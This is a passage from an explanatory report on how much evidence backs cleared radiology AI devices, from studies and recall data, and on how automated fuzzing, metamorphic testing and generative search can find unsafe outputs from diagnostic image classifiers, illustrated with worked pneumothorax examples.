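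| Antonissen and colleagues | 173 European, radiology | Peer-reviewed paper found through product or company names | 66% |

The 0.9% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of products with published evidence. The count of three is more reliable, at least as an order of magnitude, because Lin and colleagues also found patient outcomes in only three summaries. If the true number were ten times higher, it would still be about 2% of devices.

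A published paper may still be weak evidence. Of the newer papers that Antonissen and colleagues reviewed, 45% were independent of the vendor and 16% were prospective. Only 31% of the products had any study that measured more than the software's own accuracy, such as its effect on radiologists' diagnoses. European buyers have little other evidence, because the clinical evidence that manufacturers submit for a CE mark is not public. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology products for transparency, and the scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%.

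Hospitals sometimes run their own tests after buying a product, and audits of FDA documents do not count these. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on 5,042 CT scans at a London hospital trust. Two radiologists reviewed all 93 scans that the software had flagged, but the team lacked the staff and money to review more than 107 of the thousands it had not flagged. To calculate sensitivity for the whole set, the team assumed that every unreviewed negative was correct. Even if the radiologists had found no clots in those 107 scans, by the rule of three almost 3% of unflagged scans could contain one, which could mean more than 100 patients with missed clots among the rest.

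### What recalls can show

If thin evidence lets bad products onto the market, they might later be recalled. A recall is a manufacturer's removal or correction of a product that breaks FDA's rules. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some repeatedly, for 182 recall events in total. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the specialty and the period of clearance.

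An association like this can help a hospital decide which products to watch. It does not show that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls, because devices without a study may differ in other ways that make recalls more likely, such as their hardware. FDA's list includes scanners and other machines with built-in AI, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. They also recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. Hardware could therefore explain the gap between devices with and without a study, even if clinical studies had no effect on recalls. For example, the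 full gap would appear if 57% of the devices without a study included hardware, compared with 5% of those with one.

Once the model accounted for hardware and other factors, the association was much weaker. Devices with no information about a clinical study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Ren and colleagues still report the missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that it raised the hazard. For a typical radiology device combining software and hardware, with no reported safety problems, the model predicted a first-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. These results are consistent with clinical studies having a modest benefit or none.

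Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a classifier finds disease. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) attribute 42% of 162 recalls to software design, a category that covers every kind of software fault. Lin and colleagues give examples for 40 recalled devices, including a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, images that could appear flipped, and a viewer that could open another patient's scan. Only one example plainly describes software whose sensitivity was too low. Lee and colleagues put 109 of their 182 events under "diagnostic or measurement errors", which can also include hardware faults. Even a good classifier misses some patients, so a single missed pneumothorax is not a defect. If the misses are concentrated on one type of scanner, somebody has to collect and compare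 the cases to find that pattern before it can lead to a recall.

### Robustness testing is missing from the audits

None of these audits recorded whether manufacturers had tested their software on blurred, rotated or otherwise altered images. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, an audit of products approved in Japan, came closest. It noted whether companies gave information by scanner vendor and by site, and whether they broke down performance by any technical variable. These items cover differences among images a company had already collected.

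Some manufacturers do related tests. The manufacturer of THINQ, a brain-imaging product, checked that it gave reproducible results on repeat scans of the same people, according to a summary quoted by Lin and colleagues. Petrick and colleagues say that such studies can demonstrate robustness but are less common in medical imaging, partly because a second scan may expose the patient to more radiation. They suggest that such studies are easier to do with photographs of skin lesions. They also say that regulatory science lacks systematic ways to address robustness to differences in scanners, patients and types of disease.

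Manufacturers may have run stress tests and kept the results in the confidential file. Academic researchers have less reason to hide such results, but they rarely seem to report them either. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* looked in 213 studies for measures of how performance changed with added noise, lower resolution or a different source of images, and found none it could extract. These were research models rather than products, but the finding suggests that secrecy is not the only reason stress test results are missing.

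### Does it matter less if a doctor reads the image anyway?

Almost all of these products assist a clinician. McNamara and colleagues found only one application for which the FDA had cleared software to interpret images on its own. Asking for less evidence is reasonable when a doctor will check the result, and requiring a trial with thousands of patients for every triage tool would be excessive.

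For triage software, this argument holds only if clinicians use the product as intended. FDA has written to remind healthcare providers that triage software for blocked arteries in the brain is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage. The agency was presumably concerned that some clinicians might take the absence of an alert to mean there was no blockage.

Software that marks or diagnoses findings relies on doctors to catch its mistakes, and a reader study is the usual way to find out whether they do. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists who performed well still did so with AI, while weaker ones did not necessarily improve. This safeguard may therefore be weakest for patients whose scans are read by weaker radiologists. Petrick and colleagues note that reader studies often include more disease than a clinic would see and give readers less information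 about each patient. These studies can therefore miss problems that arise in everyday use.

Abulibdeh and colleagues did not record how autonomous each device was, so their audit cannot show whether the products with the least human supervision have the most evidence. But a doctor's presence is a weak reason to do less standalone testing. A radiologist sees one patient at a time and may never learn that the software keeps failing on images from a particular scanner. A manufacturer can check for this on thousands of stored images.

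## What counts as an unsafe output from a diagnostic classifier?

Whether a diagnostic classifier's output is unsafe depends on the patient. A pneumothorax score of 0.08 is correct for a healthy patient but dangerous for one with a collapsing lung, so a program can't identify unsafe scores from the number alone. For some other machines, a program can check the output directly. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested software that controls electrical stimulation in visual implants, where a current above a fixed limit is unsafe whatever the input was.

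To count failures, testers therefore need a test oracle, which *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) defines as a mechanism for verifying whether a system's output is correct for a given input. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. For a stored X-ray, the reference standard serves as the oracle. But if a program has altered the X-ray or generated a new one, nobody has diagnosed that exact image. Testers have four main substitutes, all of which miss some real errors and can report spurious violations, where the classifier did nothing wrong.

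### Carrying over a known diagnosis

The simplest substitute is to take an image with a known diagnosis, change it in a way that should not affect the diagnosis, and keep the original label. For example, if a CT scan confirmed a pneumothorax, rotating the patient's chest X-ray by 4 degrees does not change that diagnosis. A classifier that stops flagging the pneumothorax after the rotation has missed a known disease.

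The label becomes wrong if the change alters what the image shows. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens with everyday images. They ran five programs that alter or generate images until a classifier gets them wrong, and asked 220 crowd workers what the images showed. In one task, every image was supposed to show a house number 5. People still saw a 5 in only 38% of the valid images on average, and in 9% for the two worst programs. So in most cases the classifier was correct not to label the image a 5. A search makes this problem more likely because it keeps images that change the classifier's output, including those in which the digit itself has changed.

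Rotating an X-ray by 4 degrees does not change whether the patient has a pneumothorax, so these rates do not apply to simple changes like that. Lowering the contrast is riskier because the edge of a collapsed lung is often a faint line. A generative model that redraws the lungs could remove all signs of the disease from the image.

Automatic filters are of limited help because they check whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it still has the same label. For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used human reviewers instead. In the house-number task, two such filters approved every image from a program that had preserved only 9% of the labels. Keeping the generator close to typical images works better. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), reviewers accepted 44% of the failure-revealing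 handwritten digits without this restriction and 80% at the best setting.

A missed disease should count as an unsafe output only if the test image could come from a real patient and its correct diagnosis is known. Even then, the test covers only images similar to those that someone has already diagnosed, and any mistakes in those diagnoses carry over into the results.

### Metamorphic relations

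A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. The tester can check it by comparing two outputs, without knowing the correct diagnosis. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (*Testing Deep Learning Models*, 2022) describe a publicly available classifier that labelled a photograph as a white shark, then as a washbasin after the photograph was flipped left to right. The flip should not have changed the label, so at least one of the labels is wrong and, as they point out, both could be.

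The rule that flipping an image should not change a classifier's output is less reliable in medicine. A flipped chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, as in a rare congenital condition, so a classifier may be right to report a new abnormality.

Some relations are mathematically certain. For example, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues proved in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) that shuffling the order of the training images cannot affect one type of classifier. Using such relations, they caught 71% of the bugs they had planted in two programs. Clinical relations rest on medical judgement, which can be mistaken.

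Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose five checks before anyone uses a clinical relation, which is a rule for how a change in the input should affect the prediction. A published guideline should support the relation, doctors should review it, real patient data should show the claimed direction, the change must be medically plausible, and the tester must write the relation as a formula with a tolerance. They then tried five relations on three models that predict heart disease from patient records, before doing the doctors' review or the data check. One relation was that more ST depression, a warning sign on a heart tracing, should not lower the predicted risk. The models, whose AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.90, broke it for 77% to 87% of the 61 test patients.

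These rates are poor evidence about the models. Another relation required that changing a patient's sex not change the prediction, but men tend to develop heart disease earlier than women, so a good model may need to use sex. The labels may also have been swapped. About 46% of the patients in the original data had heart disease, whereas Wu and colleagues report 54.5%, which is close to the share without it. If the labels were swapped, models that had correctly learned what ST depression means would appear to break the relation on ST depression. The AUC would be just as good either way, so the relation would have exposed an error in the data that the AUC had hidden.

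A classifier's output can be stable and still be wrong. A classifier that gives every X-ray a score of 0.20 passes any test that only requires the score to stay the same. A classifier that misses the same pneumothorax before and after every rotation passes too.

### Disagreement and expert review

Testers can also run two classifiers on the same image and see whether they disagree. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for images on which two models of similar accuracy give different answers, mainly to help organisations choose between the models. If one model reports a pneumothorax and the other does not, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The method also cannot detect errors that both models make.

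The remaining option is to ask an expert what the altered image shows. An expert can reject an image that no patient could have produced and notice when an alteration has removed the disease. But a search can produce far more images than radiologists have time to read. If they read only the reported violations, they will miss errors among the images that passed.

People also disagree about altered images. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a house number was valid for only 68% to 76% of the images, depending on the program. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) therefore reports how often reviewers were unsure and how well they agreed, alongside the share of images whose original label still applied. A radiologist may overlook a small pneumothorax on an altered X-ray for the same reason the classifier does, so the patient's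 original CT scan can be better evidence than a new reading of the X-ray.

A sensible approach is probably to start from well-confirmed diagnoses, limit the search to changes that experts have approved in advance, and have them check a sample of the results. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) offer a way to decide how large the changes can be. They showed about 2,000 people original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether the photographs contained a car. They set the classifier's limit at the amount of change where people's accuracy dropped. For X-rays, the participants would have to be radiologists with much more time per image, which would make the experiment far more expensive.

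### Requirements as inequalities

A search program needs each safety requirement in a form it can compute. Downing and colleagues write each limit as a quantity V, which is positive when the output breaks the limit and zero or negative otherwise, and the same form works for a classifier. In the table below, s is the score for the original image, s′ the score for the altered one, T the threshold and ε the tolerance. The classifier's confidence is the larger of s′ and 1 − s′, so a score of 0.05 for the altered image is a "no" with 0.95 confidence.

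| Requirement | V (positive means a violation) | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a disease known to be present | T − s′ | The original diagnosis |
| Keep the score stable under a harmless change | Size of the change in score − ε | Metamorphic relation |
| Do not lower the score when a lesion gets larger | s − s′ − ε | Metamorphic relation |
| Do not answer confidently on an unreadable image | Confidence − highest confidence allowed | Expert review |

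The larger-lesion requirement may not suit a classifier that scores lung nodules and masses separately. Radiologists call a nodule wider than 3 centimetres a mass, so the classifier could rightly lower its nodule score as the lesion grows.

A stability requirement, which limits how much a classifier's score may change, cannot replace a requirement based on the diagnosis. With a tolerance of 0.10 and an alert threshold of 0.50, a fall from 0.97 to 0.85 violates the stability requirement even though the alert stays on, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 is allowed even though it removes the alert.

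The last requirement exists because a neural network returns a score for any image of the right size. Riccio and Tonella note that an animal classifier will name an animal even when shown a car. Hospitals do encounter unsuitable images. *A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography* describes 632 real-world tests of a hip-fracture classifier. The researchers excluded 45 of them because the image was poor quality, was the wrong type (such as a chest X-ray or a CT scan) or showed a child, so the reported sensitivity of 91% does not cover those images.

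Since a single violation does not prove that a classifier is defective, Hu and colleagues set requirements for its average behavior. One requires accuracy on altered images, within the limit that people tolerate, to be at least as high as on the originals. Another compares the classifier's answers before and after the change, so it needs no labels. Testers must be 95% confident that the classifier meets each requirement, so it can fail simply because the test is too small. When Hu and colleagues added noise to photographs, one well-known classifier failed, although its accuracy loss of 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61, was consistent with no loss.

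### A score that falls from 0.81 to 0.46

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax confirmed by CT, and a classifier gives the image a score of 0.81. A program then rotates the image by 4 degrees and lowers its contrast, and the score falls to 0.46. The new score is below the threshold of 0.50, and the drop exceeds the tolerance of 0.10, but a radiologist can still see the pneumothorax in the altered image.

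The classifier has missed a known disease, with V = 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04. It has also violated the stability requirement, with V = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. The other two requirements do not apply, because nobody enlarged the lesion and the image is readable. If the threshold were 0.40, the classifier would still flag the pneumothorax and only the stability violation would remain. Either way, the tester should next try the rotation and the contrast change separately to find out which one causes the failure, or whether it takes both.

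Now suppose there was no CT scan, and the original diagnosis came from a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. A second radiologist thinks the supposed lung edge is a skin fold, which can look very similar. If the second radiologist is right, the score of 0.46 is correct and the original 0.81 was a false alarm. The tester can no longer count the 0.46 as a missed disease and should record it as undetermined, not as a pass. The stability violation still counts because it does not depend on the diagnosis. The product would raise an alert for one version of the image and not for the other, and one of those answers must be wrong. But the violation is less worrying than before, since some instability is understandable in a case where radiologists disagree.

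The lower contrast might also have made the lung edge impossible for any radiologist to see. Both violations would then be spurious, and only the requirement for unreadable images would apply. If that requirement limits confidence to 0.80, the classifier passes at 0.54, but the product would raise no alert and give no warning about the image. A better requirement would be for the product to reject unreadable images and notify the user.

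### Weighing violations by harm

The harm from a wrong output depends on the finding and on what clinicians do with the output, not on how far the score is from the alert threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a pneumothorax that scores 0.49 gets no alert, and neither does one that scores 0.05. Testers therefore need a separate weight for harm.

For triage software, FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists the main risks. Failing to prioritise an image with an urgent finding can delay that patient's care, while an alert can push other patients' images down the queue.

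Suppose a test of diagnostic software finds 4 missed pneumothoraces and 100 false alarms, and clinicians judge a miss to be 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. The weighted total is 300, and two thirds of it comes from the misses. If the classifier is used only for triage, a radiologist still reads every image, so the clinicians might reduce the weight of a miss to 10. The total falls to 140, most of it from false alarms. If the software instead cleared normal X-rays on its own, nobody would catch its misses. With a weight of 500, the total would be 2,100, and false alarms would make up only about 5% of it.

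FDA lists the risk that clinicians will treat the output of triage software as a diagnosis. Where they do, a miss should be weighted more like a miss by diagnostic software. Weights can also differ for the same finding. For example, the weight for a pneumothorax can depend on whether the patient already has a chest drain.

When weighted violations are added into a single score, a manufacturer can offset a missed emergency by avoiding enough false alarms. A separate limit on the most dangerous errors is safer.

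### Finding requirements through hazard analysis

Manufacturers can use ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), to work out how a device might hurt someone. This standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also covers software. According to Trevino's summary in The Auditor, the manufacturer documents the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the characteristics of the device that affect safety, and works out which events could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer then estimates the severity of the harm and its probability. A search can help identify these events, but a list of violations does not show how likely harm is.

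Incorrect information cannot injure anyone directly, but the consultancy Johner Institute describes it as one element in a chain of causes. For a pneumothorax classifier, the chain might begin when a radiographer takes a slightly tilted, underexposed X-ray of a patient who cannot sit up. The score falls below the threshold, the product raises no alert, and the image waits in the queue while the lung collapses further. A tester can apply realistic changes in tilt and exposure to other images, using hospital records to decide how large the changes should be. The alert is lost when T − s′ > 0, where T is the threshold and s′ is the score for the changed image. The wait and its consequences determine the weight given to this failure.

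Manufacturers can also base requirements on foreseeable misuse. For example, if someone might send a child's X-ray to software designed for adults, the manufacturer can require the software to reject it. The FDA's list of risks for triage software includes use on unintended patient groups and with incompatible scanners.

Checklists make it harder to overlook a cause of error. Hu and colleagues started with a list of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, kept the 954 that applied to changes in a single image, and tested eight kinds of change, including frost. A radiology department would need its own list, with entries such as patient position, exposure and metal implants.

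In June, ISO (2026) published a companion to ISO 14971 for devices that use machine learning, excluding those based on large language models or generative AI. It adds considerations specific to machine learning without introducing a new process, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). In the final draft, ISO (2026) advised manufacturers to set a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence them. For example, a manufacturer that had already seen the score fall from 0.81 to 0.46 could avoid reporting a violation of the stability requirement by raising its tolerance from 0.10 to 0.35.

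## How does an automated search for unsafe outputs work?

Once a tester has written a safety requirement as an inequality, a program can check any number of altered images against it. The difficulty is choosing which images to test, because eight kinds of change, each at ten strengths, give 100 million combinations for a single X-ray. A search uses the results of earlier tests to choose which combinations to try next.

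### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing began in ordinary software testing. A fuzzer makes random changes to an input, such as a file, runs the program on the result and records any crash. Coverage-guided fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input exercises. They keep the inputs that reach new parts and change them further.

This does not work directly on a neural network, which runs much the same code for every image. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, measured coverage from the network's activations instead, which are the numbers its neurons produce for a given image. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, built a similar tool with rules meant to stop the changes from altering what an image shows. Both tools run roughly this loop:

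1. Choose a seed from a pool of starting images.
2. Mutate it with a random change, such as added noise.
3. Run the classifier on the mutated image.
4. Check the output against the safety requirement and save any violation.
5. Measure whether the image adds coverage.
6. If it does, keep it as a new seed. Otherwise discard it.
7. Go back to step 1 until the computing budget runs out.

TensorFuzz favors recent seeds, which are presumed more likely to lead to something new, while DeepHunter favors groups of images it has seldom used. TensorFuzz mutates images only by adding noise. DeepHunter can also change the contrast, brightness or blur, and can shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. It allows only one of these four geometric changes per image, because several in a row are more likely to produce a meaningless image.

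DeepHunter also limits changes to pixel values. If a mutation affects only a small share of the pixels, it may change them by any amount; otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a set fraction of the full brightness range. This rule is reasonable for photographs of cars and animals, but a lung nodule 20 pixels wide covers only about 0.6% of a 224 by 224 X-ray. A 1% threshold for the "small share" would therefore let a program paint over the nodule and keep the original diagnosis.

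### Two rounds on an invented classifier

Suppose a pneumothorax classifier has just ten neurons and an alert threshold of 0.50. The seed is an X-ray with a pneumothorax confirmed by CT. It scores 0.88 and activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5, so coverage starts at 4/10, or 0.40. As before, the classifier must flag a known disease, so V is 0.50 minus the altered image's score, and a positive V is a violation. The program tries two mutations per round.

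| Round | Image mutated | Change | Score | V | Newly active neuron | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 5% brighter | 0.86 | −0.36 | None | 0.40 | Discard |
| 1 | Original | Rotated 3 degrees | 0.79 | −0.29 | 8 | 0.50 | Keep as seed |
| 2 | Rotated | Slight noise | 0.77 | −0.27 | None | 0.50 | Discard |
| 2 | Rotated | 15% less contrast | 0.47 | 0.03 | 9 | 0.60 | Save violation |

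The rotated image passed the test in round 1, but the program kept it because the image activated neuron 8. In round 2, that image led to a violation. If lowering the contrast of the original image would have reduced the score only to 0.74, a program that tried each change separately would have missed the failure.

TensorFuzz would also keep the last image as a seed because it adds coverage. DeepHunter would save it as a failed test but not mutate it further. Mutating a failed image can show how far the problem extends, but it can also fill the results with near-copies of one error.

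### Neuron coverage and its refinements

The coverage in this example is neuron coverage, which the creators of a tool called DeepXplore introduced in 2017. For a network with N neurons, a set of test images X and an activation threshold t, it is:

NC = (number of neurons n with aₙ(x) > t for at least one image x in X) / N

Here aₙ(x) is the output of neuron n for image x. Neuron coverage is easy to max out. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment in which 25 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits brought it close to 100%. A fuzzer that kept only images that increased coverage would soon stop keeping new ones.

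Later coverage measures are harder to satisfy or count something else. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of them. Several start from each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training images.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Split each neuron's training range into k equal sections; sections reached / (k × N) |
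| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs below the range and above it count as two regions per neuron; regions reached / (2 × N) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons pushed above their training range / N |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one image / N |
| Surprise coverage | Score how far each image's activations are from those of the training images, and split the scores into m buckets; buckets reached / m |

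For example, suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 2 during training, and three test images produce outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron counts as fully covered because one output exceeds it. With k = 4, the range is divided into four equal sections, and the outputs fall in only the lowest and highest, so the neuron's k-multisection coverage is 0.5.

TensorFuzz stores the activations of one or more layers as a list of numbers and treats an image as new if its distance to the nearest stored list exceeds a limit L. For example, with two activations, an image at (0.7, 0.6) whose nearest stored list is (0.9, 0.2) is about 0.45 away, so it would count as new if L were 0.3. This measure has no maximum, so it can guide a search but cannot give a coverage figure between 0 and 1.

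### Is coverage a good guide to faults?

Odena and Goodfellow found some evidence that automated search helps. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce an invalid number. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset triggered the fault. Their search tool, TensorFuzz, found an image that triggered it in all ten runs, while a random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples.

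TensorFuzz also compared a classifier with a copy that stored its numbers less precisely, a common way to save memory. The two classifiers agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz found altered images on which they disagreed for 70% of the starting images it tried, while a random search with the same number of mutations found none.

Both experiments used handwritten digits, and one involved a planted fault. Neither shows that high coverage means few remaining errors. Researchers later challenged that claim, and Guo and colleagues count 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing by May 2025. Li and colleagues found in 2019 that neuron-based coverage had no significant correlation with error rates on natural images. High-coverage test sets had looked effective largely because their images were designed to fool the classifier.

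In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned whether neuron coverage was a meaningful target, since pursuing it could make test images less natural. The same year, Yan and colleagues found that adding images that raised coverage did not necessarily make a classifier more robust. They also compared DeepHunter with a method that uses the network's gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel to alter the output. Their comparison and a larger follow-up by Yang and colleagues showed that gradient-based methods were better at finding errors.

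Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *DeepEvolution*, defend using neuron coverage to guide the search, but their results are mixed. They tried seven search algorithms on 50 handwritten digits. The algorithm with the highest coverage, 94.9%, found 488 errors, while another with 94.6% coverage found 1,702. On small colour photographs, the algorithm with the highest coverage also found the most errors.

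Defenders of coverage have mostly responded by changing what it counts. Some newer measures focus on the neurons that matter most to a decision, others on how the neurons in a layer vary together. Surprise coverage has done better than neuron coverage in some comparisons. Yan and colleagues found in 2024 that surprise coverage rose with the share of error-causing images in test sets of equal size, while neuron-based measures did not. But Zhou and colleagues reported in 2025 that correlations between coverage and violations of metamorphic relations changed with the size of the test set, the relation and the dataset.

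Guo and colleagues conclude that higher structural coverage does not necessarily mean better error detection, and they call for measures tied more closely to a test's purpose. They also say that researchers have not studied enough how much coverage guidance contributes to a search. A manufacturer that reported 95% neuron coverage would therefore provide little evidence of safety, even if coverage had helped its search find some failures. Another option is to measure coverage of the violations themselves.

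### Searching with a fitness function

A genetic search takes into account how close each image came to failing, which the program in the two-round example did not use. It does this with a fitness function, which scores how promising each candidate is. The search keeps the best candidates, combines them, makes small random changes and repeats the process for many generations.

For the pneumothorax classifier, the fitness could simply be V. Each candidate is a list of settings for altering the same X-ray:

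| Candidate | Rotation | Contrast | Brightness | Score | Fitness (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 degrees | No change | +5% | 0.66 | −0.16 |
| B | 1 degree | −20% | No change | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| C | None | No change | +10% | 0.84 | −0.34 |
| Child of A and B | 4 degrees | −20% | No change | 0.44 | 0.06 |

The program drops C and creates a child with A's rotation and B's other settings. The child violates the requirement, although neither parent did. A search guided by a fitness function like this tends to find failures faster than random changes if the score falls gradually on the way to a failure, but it has little guidance if the score drops suddenly. The search can also settle on a single weakness and miss others, so some tools reward candidates that differ from earlier ones.

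DeepEvolution also searches over settings for image changes, using methods modelled on the behaviour of animal groups rather than genetic ones. Its fitness function combines two counts of newly active neurons:

Fitness = 0.1 × (neurons the original image did not activate) + 1.0 × (neurons no earlier test activated)

Ben Braiek and Khomh compared DeepEvolution with TensorFuzz at finding images on which a digit classifier and its less precise copy disagreed. They set both tools to produce the same number of tests per image. From 50 starting images, TensorFuzz found 8 disagreements, while the seven versions of DeepEvolution each found between 24 and 71. The tools also changed the images in different ways, so the search algorithm may not explain all of DeepEvolution's advantage.

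### Searching among plausible images

A program can use a generative model to explore differences that rotation and contrast changes cannot produce, such as the size of a pneumothorax or which lung it is in. A generative model learns from many real images to produce new ones. It represents each image as a list of numbers, and the space of all such lists is its latent space. Changing the numbers slightly produces a slightly different image, which usually looks plausible but is not necessarily a valid test image.

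In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) ran a genetic search in this space. Their model represented each handwritten digit as a list of 400 numbers. The search started with copies of the original digit's list, added random noise to them, then combined and mutated them. The fitness function rejected any image that the classifier still gave the original's label, and ranked the rest by how close their lists were to the original's. One result was a digit that could be a 4 or a 9.

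The method also detected bad training data. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up the labels of some 0s and 1s before training. As they mixed up more labels, the search succeeded noticeably more often at turning one digit into the other, while errors on the ordinary test set increased only once many labels were wrong. A medical developer could use the same idea to look for pairs of diagnoses that a classifier confuses, although the experiment used only small images of digits.

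*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mimicry, a tool that directs the search towards a particular class. It finds the classifier's second most likely class for an image and blends in features of that class until the top two scores are nearly equal. It mainly minimises |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are those scores. For example, scores of 0.55 and 0.40 give 0.16, while 0.48 and 0.47 give 0.01.

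On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the original class fell out of the classifier's top two answers for 7% of Mimicry's images and 59% of SINVAD's. Mimicry therefore seems better suited to testing a particular pair of classes. It assumes that all class scores add up to 1, so a chest X-ray classifier that scores each finding separately would need a different target, such as each finding's alert threshold.

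*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, June 2026) describes a simpler method called LATTE. It picks an image from another class as an anchor and moves the original image at most halfway towards it in latent space. It repeats this with many other anchors. LATTE does not use the classifier's output to choose the next step, so strictly speaking it is not search-based testing.

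It still found more failures than the two searches did. The table shows results for one ImageNet classifier, with 100 starting images and the same test budget for each tool.

| Tool | Failures found | Starting images with at least one failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 815 | 42% | 72 seconds |
| Mimicry | 5,429 | 98% | 198 seconds |
| LATTE | 6,284 | 100% | 51 seconds |

The times exclude training the generative models. Duan and colleagues counted any change in the classifier's answer as a failure, though they say such changes are not necessarily errors. They also used a separate vision model to measure how much the images differed from the originals, and LATTE's differed least. That is only partly reassuring for medical images, because even a small change could remove a small pneumothorax.

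### Finding the boundary

SINVAD and Mimicry both search for the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one answer to another. For a single kind of change, such as rotation, this can take very few tests. Suppose a classifier flags a pneumothorax in the original X-ray but misses it when the image is rotated 8 degrees. The program tries 4 degrees and gets an alert, then 6 and gets none, then 5 and gets an alert. These three tests place the boundary between 5 and 6 degrees, assuming that the answer changes only once. The failure is serious if radiographers often produce X-rays tilted by 6 degrees.

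Byfield, Poulett and colleagues, in *MEDISURE*, tested a form of boundary analysis on medical images in 2024. Most of the team worked at NHS England. Their method, mix-up boundary analysis, overlays two images from different classes:

Mixed image = α × tumour image + (1 − α) × tumour-free image

As α rises from 0 to 1, the tumour image becomes more visible, and at some point the classifier should switch its answer to "tumour". The team recorded α at each switch for all pairs of images and plotted the values. They expected these values to centre on 0.5 for a classifier that treats both classes equally. A second plot showed the values of α at which the classifier made errors.

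The brain tumour dataset had 253 images, of which 38 were in the test set. Byfield and colleagues paired each of the 17 tumour-free test images with each of the 21 tumour images and made 60 mixtures per pair, or 21,420 in total. In a classifier with 97% accuracy, most switches to "tumour" came when the tumour image made up slightly less than half of the mixture. The researchers interpreted this as a slight tendency to report tumours that are not there.

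A classifier with 71% accuracy switched at about 0.3 on average. They read this as a bias towards "no tumour", but it should mean the opposite by the reasoning they applied to the better classifier. Because such a plot is easy to misread, anyone using the method should check the conclusion against the classifier's false alarms and misses.

The team also tested a breast cancer classifier with three classes (benign, malignant and normal) and 80% accuracy, taking two classes at a time. In pairs that included normal images, some answers changed after the team mixed in only a little of the other image, so those "normal" answers were fragile in a way that an accuracy figure would not show.

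No patient could produce an overlay of two people's scans, so a wrong answer on one is not a missed diagnosis. It is also unclear why 0.5 should be ideal, because a bright tumour may remain visible at 40% strength and doctors might well want the classifier to report it. The 21,420 mixtures come from 38 images, so they are weak evidence about other patients. The method seems most useful as a quick check for a classifier that favours one answer, particularly for a hospital or regulator that can see only the product's output.

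### What each method needs and tends to find

| Method | Access to the classifier | Diagnoses or class labels | Generative model | Main computing cost | Tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz, DeepHunter | Activations and outputs | Only if the requirement uses them | No | Many classifier runs, plus measuring coverage | Failures after simple changes; rare numerical faults |
| DeepEvolution | Activations and outputs | Only if the requirement uses them | No | Many runs over several generations | Failures after combined changes |
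| SINVAD | Predicted class | Not for the search | Yes | Training the model; many runs in sequence | Ambiguous images; pairs of classes that the classifier confuses |
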